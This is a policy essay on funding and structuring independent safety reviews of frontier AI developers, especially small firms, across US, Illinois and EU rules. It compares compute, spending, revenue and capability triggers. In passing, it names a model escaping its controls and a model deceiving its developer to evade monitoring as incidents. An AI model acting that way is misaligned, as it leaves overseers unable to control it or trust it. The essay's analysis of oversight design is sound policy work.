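A non-profit can fall into the top tier of the EU's rules for online platforms. Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act* points out that Wikipedia was the only one of the first 19 designated services with a non-profit host. That host, the Wikimedia Foundation, must buy the same kind of yearly audit as Meta.

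Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so other companies may earn most of the money from their work. The American thresholds are the same for them as for other developers. Their reviews could also be harder, because the reviewer should consider what a model can do after strangers have modified it. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, outside experts commented on tests in which OpenAI had trained the model further to increase its dangerous abilities, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer can't recall weights after releasing them, so a cheap review after release is a poor substitute for review beforehand.

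Firms that modify someone else's model may not know whether they count as frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's compute count includes the original training as well as fine-tuning, so under a literal reading, a start-up that spent $200,000 adapting a frontier model could itself be a frontier developer. It would then have the bottom tier's reporting duties but would not have to hire an auditor. If Illinois counted training the same way, a large bank that adapted such a model might need an auditor there because of its banking revenue.

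### Staff time, delays and leaks

Besides the reviewer's fee, a review takes up the developer's staff time. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours. For a developer with 40 employees who each work 1,800 hours a year, that is 1.4% of their total hours. But perhaps only five of them understand the model well enough to answer the reviewer's questions. If those five did all the work, it would take 11% of their working year.

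A large company has more people to share the work, but its information is often scattered across departments, which Homewood and colleagues say can prolong a review. They suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving lawyers early and doing an internal review first. A small firm can do all three without weakening the outside check.

Waiting for a reviewer could cost a developer more than the reviewer's fee. A developer at the federal middle-tier minimum spends about $26 million on AI every four weeks. If the wait wasted a tenth of that, the developer would lose $2.6 million. However, the federal and Illinois audits run on a yearly schedule, and a developer can release a model before finishing one. The EU code is more likely to cause a delay because its outside evaluation is part of the assessment before release.

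Secrets can also leak through outside reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The AI evaluator METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models through its account. METR had another notable incident earlier that year and believes that neither exposed sensitive information.

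A leak could do more damage to a small developer than to a large one, because the small developer's only valuable asset may be one set of weights. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own systems and recording every file the reviewer opens. The review may also find weaknesses that an attacker would otherwise have used.

A bad finding can also have legal consequences. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that regulators and opponents in court may use audit reports as evidence. A small company with one lawyer might spend heavily on legal advice before letting an auditor in. The developer bears this cost, but the public gains if fear of a lawsuit makes the company fix a problem.

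### The queue for reviewers

A developer that can afford a review may still not find anyone to do it. If each audit took eight people four months, everyone at Apollo Research and the 25 technical staff METR lists besides its leaders could together finish about 15 a year, doing no other work.

The estimated few hundred specialists in frontier AI safety evaluation might be enough to audit the few companies in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. They would be far too few if regulators wanted a similar audit of every model above the EU's compute threshold. A hundred such audits would take 267 person-years, or nearly all of those specialists' time for a year.

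Even the first calculation is too optimistic. METR lives on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses their free computing credits, so legislators can't assume it would become a commercial auditor. Both organisations also do research, and AI companies often hire away people with the right skills, as Kahn reports.

The shortage already affects large developers' reviews. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often share one connection to it, with limited use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says this is because testers depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, and so have to "stay on their good side". A compulsory review with guaranteed access could relieve that pressure, but it would also increase demand for the same testers.

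Small developers may have to wait longest for an assessor. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors currently choose work partly by how risky a system seems and how much they expect to learn from it. An unremarkable model from an unknown company ranks low on both. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but it becomes a problem when the company has a legal deadline.

The FRONTIER Act makes allowance for a shortage of IVOs but not for a shortage of auditors. A middle-tier developer that couldn't find an auditor within its 90 days could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Six days at the maximum would cost as much as three years of the assumed fee. A prosecutor might be lenient, but a small firm would be unwise to rely on that.

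### Would compulsory review protect the largest companies?

NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, a US government report, records critics' objection that compulsory evaluation falls hardest on smaller businesses. Established companies can spread a fixed cost over more revenue, and they already know the evaluators. One evaluator, METR, has tested models or assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a newcomer would be asking for time from people its rivals have worked with for years.

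Licensing could make this worse by reducing the number of reviewers and letting those who remain charge more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the licensed audits in an earlier draft of the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic support some audit requirements, which is consistent with the suspicion that large companies expect to cope with audits better than their challengers.

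Supporters reply that the rules leave start-ups alone, as Scott Franklin did in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A company enters the federal bill's middle tier only after spending at least $1 billion on AI, which is about 170 times the assumed cost of three years of review. A company that can raise that much is unlikely to stop competing because of the review fee.

Outside review could even help a newcomer. A hospital may already trust a famous developer but want evidence before it trusts an unknown one. Brundage told Kahn that business customers, insurers and investors might start to demand audits. A start-up with a credible report could then win a contract that it couldn't have won on reputation alone.

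The reply is convincing about fees but weaker about timing. Illinois and the federal bill give existing companies a year or more to prepare for their first audit, but a company that reaches the threshold later gets only 90 days. It can anticipate reaching the threshold, but it must compete for an auditor with companies that already have one. Giving newcomers more time would remove much of the existing companies' advantage without permanently exempting anyone.

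### Cheaper review without a weaker reviewer

A longer phase-in gives a small developer time to write records and find an auditor. It also spreads out demand while new reviewers train, which matters in California, which has until January 2028 to certify its first IVOs. The reviewer can be fully independent once the duty begins, but until then readers must rely on the developer's own claims. A year might be reasonable for a company that already publishes its test results, if it must still report serious incidents.

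Reviewing less often also keeps the reviews independent. A review every 18 months instead of every 12 would mean two reviews over three years instead of three, saving up to $2 million of the $6 million. The saving would be smaller if the reviewer had to learn the system again each time. A longer interval is risky for a model that changes often. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They describe early tools that automatically check whether a model's public behaviour has changed. A regulator could bring the next review forward when such a tool detects a change or when the developer makes a major new release.

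A narrower scope makes each review cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. This avoids the expense of designing and running separate tests. Even an outsider with no financial ties to the developer may miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for. It would be safer to let a regulator choose what a review leaves out, and to keep independent tests for the risks where a mistake would do the most harm.

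Shared reviews reduce duplication. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that, for some risks, assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing each model when it comes out. Four small developers could share a review team in the same way, and the team would design its tests and write its methods only once.

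Reviewers could also reuse results. If three start-ups adapt the same open-weight model, one evaluator can test the original and then check only what each start-up changed. Hugging Face's article recommends publishing the full records of each test in a common format, because the next evaluator can seldom build on a single score. Sharing doesn't compromise independence as long as the evaluator decides which old results to accept. But some tests must stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them.

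A public examiner could remove the fee. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes an earlier federal draft that would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre from 2027 to 2029. Divided among 20 developers, that would be $5 million each a year, though the centre would also have had other work. The draft would also have allowed the centre to charge large developers and IVOs.

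A government can hire outside experts to evaluate models. The EU's AI Office chose a group led by FAR.AI to assess models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Under such a contract, the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. But the evaluator depends on the government for its next contract, so it needs some protection if officials would prefer a different answer.

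A common fund could offer a small developer the same relief without relying on taxpayers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. It estimates that each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million.

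If the federal middle-tier developer joined and all of its $1 billion in spending counted, it would pay $500,000 over 36 months instead of $6 million. A company that spent $100 billion a year would pay $150 million over the same period. Even if its own reviews cost $30 million, the remaining $120 million would cover a $5.5 million shortfall for each of 21 small developers.

This arrangement is the most attractive of these remedies because it strengthens independence and cuts the small firm's cost. But it wouldn't fix the shortage of experts, and a voluntary fund could lose most of its income if two or three large companies left. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, could start the fund and an independent non-profit could run it. A compulsory levy would be safer, because a company unhappy with an assessor's report couldn't withhold the next year's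 money.

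## Which measure should decide how independent the reviewer must be

If a common fund can pay for the forty-person company to have the same reviewer as its largest rival, cost is no longer a good reason to accept a less independent one. The other arguments for treating small developers differently depend on how well a company's size indicates how dangerous its models are. Most existing rules and proposals use size somewhere, but few use it to decide how independent the reviewer must be.

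| Regime | What triggers outside review | Who reviews | Who selects and pays | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and AI spending | Private auditor, joined by a licensed IVO in the top tier | Developer selects and may pay the auditor; payment of IVOs left to regulation | No outside review unless the firm meets both financial thresholds |
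| Illinois law | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Private auditor | Developer | Exempt |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | As in Illinois | Private auditor and evaluator | Developer, unless the state arranges funding | Exempt |
| EU code | Model's capabilities, presumed high above 10^25 operations | Private evaluator | Developer | Same evaluator, simpler oversight inside the firm |
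| Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Closeness to the best models | Private auditor | Someone other than the developer pays from the third level | None |
| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training spending | Government, perhaps joined later by IVOs | Developer and government each select an IVO in the last phase; fees pass through a fund | Exempt below the spending threshold |
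| US listed companies, section 404(b) | Value of publicly held shares, and revenue | Registered auditor | Company | No outside check of controls, but still an audit of the accounts |
| US banks, Part 363 | Total assets | Outside auditor | Bank | Fewer independent directors on the audit committee; smallest banks exempt |
| US defence contractors, CMMC | Sensitivity of the information | Contractor, private assessor or government | Contractor selects and pays a private assessor; government pays its own | None based on size |
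| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Private auditor | Platform | Exempt |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Likely pollution | Private auditor | Software selects; plant pays a fixed fee | None based on size |

Most of the size-based rules, such as the Illinois law, simply exempt small firms. Among the AI laws and bills, only the FRONTIER Act would require a more independent outside reviewer as a developer grows, and it would do so only between its middle and top tiers.

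The bank rules and the EU code relax independence requirements for smaller firms, but only for people inside the firm. CMMC and the levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues call for a more independent reviewer as the danger increases, whatever the firm's size. No regime in the table that is now in force lets a firm use a less independent outside reviewer because it is small, so lawmakers who tried this would have no track record to learn from.

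### Why size might matter

Large developers usually have the most capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Few companies can afford to keep up. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. A new kind of danger will probably appear first at one of these firms, before anyone has agreed on how to test for it. The reviewer will then have to rely heavily on judgement, which is when independence matters most.

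Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from a company as a whole and not from any one of its models. Suppose a developer has a model that can carry out long projects on its own but knows little biology, and a weaker model trained on restricted biological data. Each might pass its own tests, but the two together could be dangerous. A company with only one model can't create this kind of combination. A large developer also has more users, so an attack on its system could disrupt many businesses at once, even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

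Large developers can pay more and have more influence over the reviewers they hire. Suppose an evaluator gets half its income from a leading developer and 5% from a start-up. The leading developer can also offer jobs and early access to its next model. Even if both clients sign identical contracts, the evaluator is less independent of the leading developer. Large developers might therefore need stricter rules just to make their reviewers as independent as a start-up's.

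This is a good argument for scaling by size, but it depends on the client's share of the reviewer's income, and size is a poor measure of that. The Gujarat plants whose auditors invented readings were small or medium-sized. A limit on how much a reviewer may earn from one client deals with the problem directly, whatever the client's size.

Another reason to concentrate on large companies, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that governments have few officials who understand frontier AI. A high spending threshold lets those officials spend their time on the firms where they can learn most, and it avoids rules that would push start-ups out of the market.

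### Why size might mislead

A model's ability to help someone attack a power grid doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs. CCIA, the technology trade group that opposed the Illinois audit, also says that small entities can build models as capable and risky as those of large developers. The point is sound, though CCIA makes it to criticize size thresholds, not to ask for more audits.

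A small firm may also have weaker safeguards. A firm with forty employees might have one security specialist and nobody whose only job is to question a release. Direct evidence is scarce because outsiders have rarely examined small developers. Brundage and colleagues report that "fast followers" and open-weight developers, such as Meta, Mistral and xAI, have been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors. Meta is one of the world's richest companies, so this suggests that size is a poor guide to a developer's willingness to be examined.

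Readers also have fewer other sources of evidence about a small firm. Journalists, academics and rival companies examine every release from a leading developer, and hundreds of employees could expose a false claim. An unknown developer's safety report might be the only information about its model. Its managers may be under more pressure to release on time, since a company with one product can fail if it delays a release by six months. A large company has a reputation to protect and other products to sell in the meantime.

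These arguments undermine the case for letting a small developer use a reviewer it can influence. A small developer may still need less review than a large one, because a company with one model has fewer things to check.

### Four possible triggers

A law needs a measurable trigger. Training compute, AI spending, revenue and tested capability each have different weaknesses.

| Trigger | Link to risk | Measurement | Evasion | Durability |
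|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate, and weakening | Easy, even before training | Possible by building on other models | Poor |
| AI spending | Moderate for the company, weak for a single model | Fairly easy from internal accounts | Fairly hard if affiliates count | Fair |
| Revenue | Weak | Easy for the company, hard for outsiders | Hard without losing sales | Fair, with adjustment for inflation |
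| Tested capability | Strong | Hard, and mostly late | Easy if the developer runs the tests | Good if someone keeps the tests current |

A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and its cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Heim and Koessler add that a measure based on compute is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally get a weaker model.

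That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Heim and Koessler themselves reported that improvements made after the main training run could help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, although fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the number of operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

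*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let the model use more compute when it answers. None of the regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer.

The count also depends on which operations the law includes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its final training run, 1.5 × 10^25 on a version it abandons and 10^25 to generate training data with another model. The final run alone is below the US threshold, but the total, 1.05 × 10^26, is above it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out abandoned versions and repeated work would let developers hide large parts of their development from oversight.

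Compute thresholds are becoming both too broad and too narrow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 operations. It forecasts about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending on how much companies invest. The forecasts exclude versions made by further training an existing model, so a law that counts those versions separately would cover more models. The number of companies covered would be smaller, since one company can train several models.

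Meanwhile, developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

C = 10^26 / g^t

After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the slow rate and 2.8 × 10^22 at the fast one. A fixed threshold would miss the model in both cases. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator might also want to raise a threshold, because the models it covers turn out to pose little risk or to exempt the less wealthy developers who can now reach it. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases to the threshold.

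*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misses what the thresholds are for. They want compute to bring a model to a regulator's attention, and other evidence to determine most of the developer's duties. Flagging a model by mistake would be much more serious if compute alone determined how independent the reviewer had to be than if the only result were an unnecessary notification.

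Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer AI spending as the trigger. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A spending trigger covers experiments, security failures and internal uses that are unrelated to one model's compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect leading companies' spending to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often.

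A developer could try to split its spending among several companies, but courts and regulators have long experience treating companies under common control as one. Free computing could be a bigger loophole. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so if an investor gave a developer $400 million worth of computing, the developer could argue that it had spent nothing on it.

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it misses dangerous models developed cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, regulating large companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest.

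Revenue has the weakest link to risk. It roughly indicates how many customers a developer has and whether it can pay for a review, but a model that the developer uses only internally may earn nothing. California combined a revenue threshold with a compute threshold to spare smaller companies and less capable systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Bargaining strongly influenced the level of California's threshold. An Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to protect small start-ups, and the final law uses $500 million. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase and the removal of the audits among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. $500 million may still be a reasonable figure for deciding who can afford an audit, but it has little to do with which models are dangerous.

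When California reviews its definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A private company's revenue is hard for outsiders to verify.

Tested capability is the measure most closely linked to risk, but testing is slow, expensive and open to manipulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that if a bad result brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. It could run the test with too little computing power, or never build a harder version of the test. Someone other than the developer therefore has to run the test.

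Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to write and regularly update a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities. This definition would track risk more closely than a number in a statute can. But if its threshold always rose with the newest models, it would have the same weakness as Brundage and colleagues' definition.

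### Billions in spending and no revenue

Suppose a company called Heron has spent $12 billion over three years and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has no revenue, because it uses the model only for its own research.

Heron has spent enough to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but it has no revenue, so it stays in the bottom tier, where it needs no safety framework, auditor or IVO. Under the U.S. House text, a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Heron never does, so it wouldn't have to publish any safety documentation. The government would depend mostly on Heron's own incident reports.

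A different owner could give Heron very different duties, even if its model and safeguards stayed the same. If a retailer with $20 billion in yearly sales controlled Heron through a holding company, those sales would count, and Heron would need both an auditor and an IVO. If six investment funds each owned a sixth of it, their revenue probably wouldn't count. California also counts affiliates' revenue, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors.

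A company without customers exposes fewer people to harmful answers from its model, which is one defence of the revenue test. But a thief could steal Heron's weights, or the model could escape its controls, whether or not Heron has customers. Heron also doesn't need the test to make review affordable. Even if review cost $10 million a year, three years of it would be 0.25% of what Heron has spent.

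Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test. Requiring an auditor for any company that meets either test would be a mistake, because a bank that adapted a frontier model for its own staff could then need one just because it had more than $50 million in revenue. ARI's blueprint and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law both use spending without revenue, so either would cover Heron.

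### A cheap model that matches the frontier

Suppose a twenty-person company called Wren spends $4 million on a small model and trains it on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. The leading model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, while Wren's takes 5 × 10^24. On general tests, Wren's model matches the best model from eight months earlier.

Wren is far below every compute and spending threshold in the American laws and bills. It is at half the EU's threshold, although the Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities. New York's RAISE Act once had a clause covering distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed it, as Maldonado reports.

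Restoring such a clause wouldn't be enough. *Practical Principles* recommends counting the compute behind the leading model, which would bring Wren's total to 3.05 × 10^26. But Wren may not know that figure, because its rival has no duty to tell it. Even if Wren counted as a frontier developer, it would be exempt from outside review under the FRONTIER Act and in Illinois because it has so little money.

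Wren has a reasonable argument for lighter review. If the leading model has been on sale for eight months, an outsider may already have tested it, and banks and hospitals have had time to prepare for what it can do, so Wren's model might add little to the danger. The EU code's exemption for models that are no riskier than one already assessed rests on similar reasoning.

However, Wren has copied the leading developer's abilities but may not have copied its safeguards. The leading developer might block accounts that ask about weapons and watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Wren may do neither, and if it publishes the weights, nobody will be able to do either. An evaluator would have to test Wren's own system to find out which safeguards it has.

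Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, Wren would need at least the lightest audit, because its model is less than a year behind the best. That audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or 7.5% to 15% of what Wren spent on the model. A shared fund would have to pay most of it, or Wren might not release the model.

A regulator would also have to find Wren, since neither its computing nor its spending would attract attention. Wren's marketing might help, because an unknown company will want to show customers that its model scores as well as a famous one. The law could require any developer whose model exceeds a certain score on public tests to notify the regulator. This requirement would work less well for a developer that kept its model private, but such a developer would have less reason to build a cheap copy of a model already on sale.

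### Compute first, then capability

No single trigger covers both Heron and Wren without also covering many harmless models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, then testing what the model can do.

This approach could determine the reviewer's independence in stages. A developer would notify the regulator before training a model above the compute threshold, and the regulator would choose an evaluator to run a short test. If the model were clearly weaker than models already reviewed, the developer could assess itself, with occasional outside checks. If it came close to a dangerous capability, the developer would need a full review by someone it could neither choose nor dismiss. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based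 on compute alone, as long as a developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

Heron would be tested under this design, but Wren would not, because it falls below the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough to include Wren would also bring in a great many ordinary models. A separate notification rule based on public test scores would be more precise.

If 100 new models a year needed the short test and each test cost $150,000, the total would be $15 million a year. A government or an industry fund could afford that, but finding enough evaluators might be harder. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad threshold can create so much demand that auditors "churn out" poor work. A regulator could start with the models most likely to be dangerous and add others as more evaluators became available.

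### A common minimum for independence

Another design would set the same minimum of independence for every developer that needs a review. The minimum could include an evaluator whom the developer doesn't choose, the evaluator's right to report missing evidence, and publication of the main findings. Larger developers would also need a company-wide review, more frequent visits and perhaps a second evaluator.

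This design uses a company's size to decide how much to check. A company with ten models, five sites and hundreds of millions of users has more to check and can pay for it, but its reviewer doesn't need more freedom to contradict it than Wren's does. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning reviewers adds little to the cost of a thorough review, so the minimum needn't be expensive.

Lawfare describes one option the US executive branch is considering for setting common rules, in which all frontier developers would have to follow the rules of an industry body supervised by a government agency. Developers could appeal the body's decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body. If its largest members wrote the rules on reviewers, they could choose requirements that were easier for them to meet than for start-ups.

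Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for reviews, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has no financial stake in damage above its policy limit. If a developer had $500 million of cover and its model caused $10 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for only 5% of the harm. An insurer would therefore be a better judge of ordinary accidents than of catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying for reviews, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work.

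### Relief that ends after an incident

A law could also give small developers lighter review until something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act's power to order an extra assessment after a serious incident applies only to the top tier. ARI would let incident reports and whistleblowers trigger an examination, but only at developers it already covers.

Extending these powers to small developers makes sense for incidents that reveal weak controls before anyone is hurt, such as a theft of weights or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. But it protects poorly against a catastrophe, because the first incident might itself kill people.

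It could also discourage reporting. Suppose a report leads to two years of independent review at a total cost of $4 million, and a developer that hides the incident has a 20% chance of discovery. If discovered, it pays a penalty *P* and the cost of the review. Considering only the money, it will report the incident if

4 < 0.2 × (P + 4)

with amounts in millions of dollars. The penalty therefore has to exceed $16 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would pass that level on the seventeenth day, if a court imposed it in full. The Illinois law seems to have no penalty for small developers, so there the developer would save money by staying silent.

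A fund could pay for the review when a developer honestly reports an incident, while developers that hid one would pay for their own. That would remove most of the reason to stay silent, but a developer with poor monitoring might never notice a theft. Such a developer would keep its lighter treatment longest, so regulators would still need to inspect some small developers that had reported nothing.
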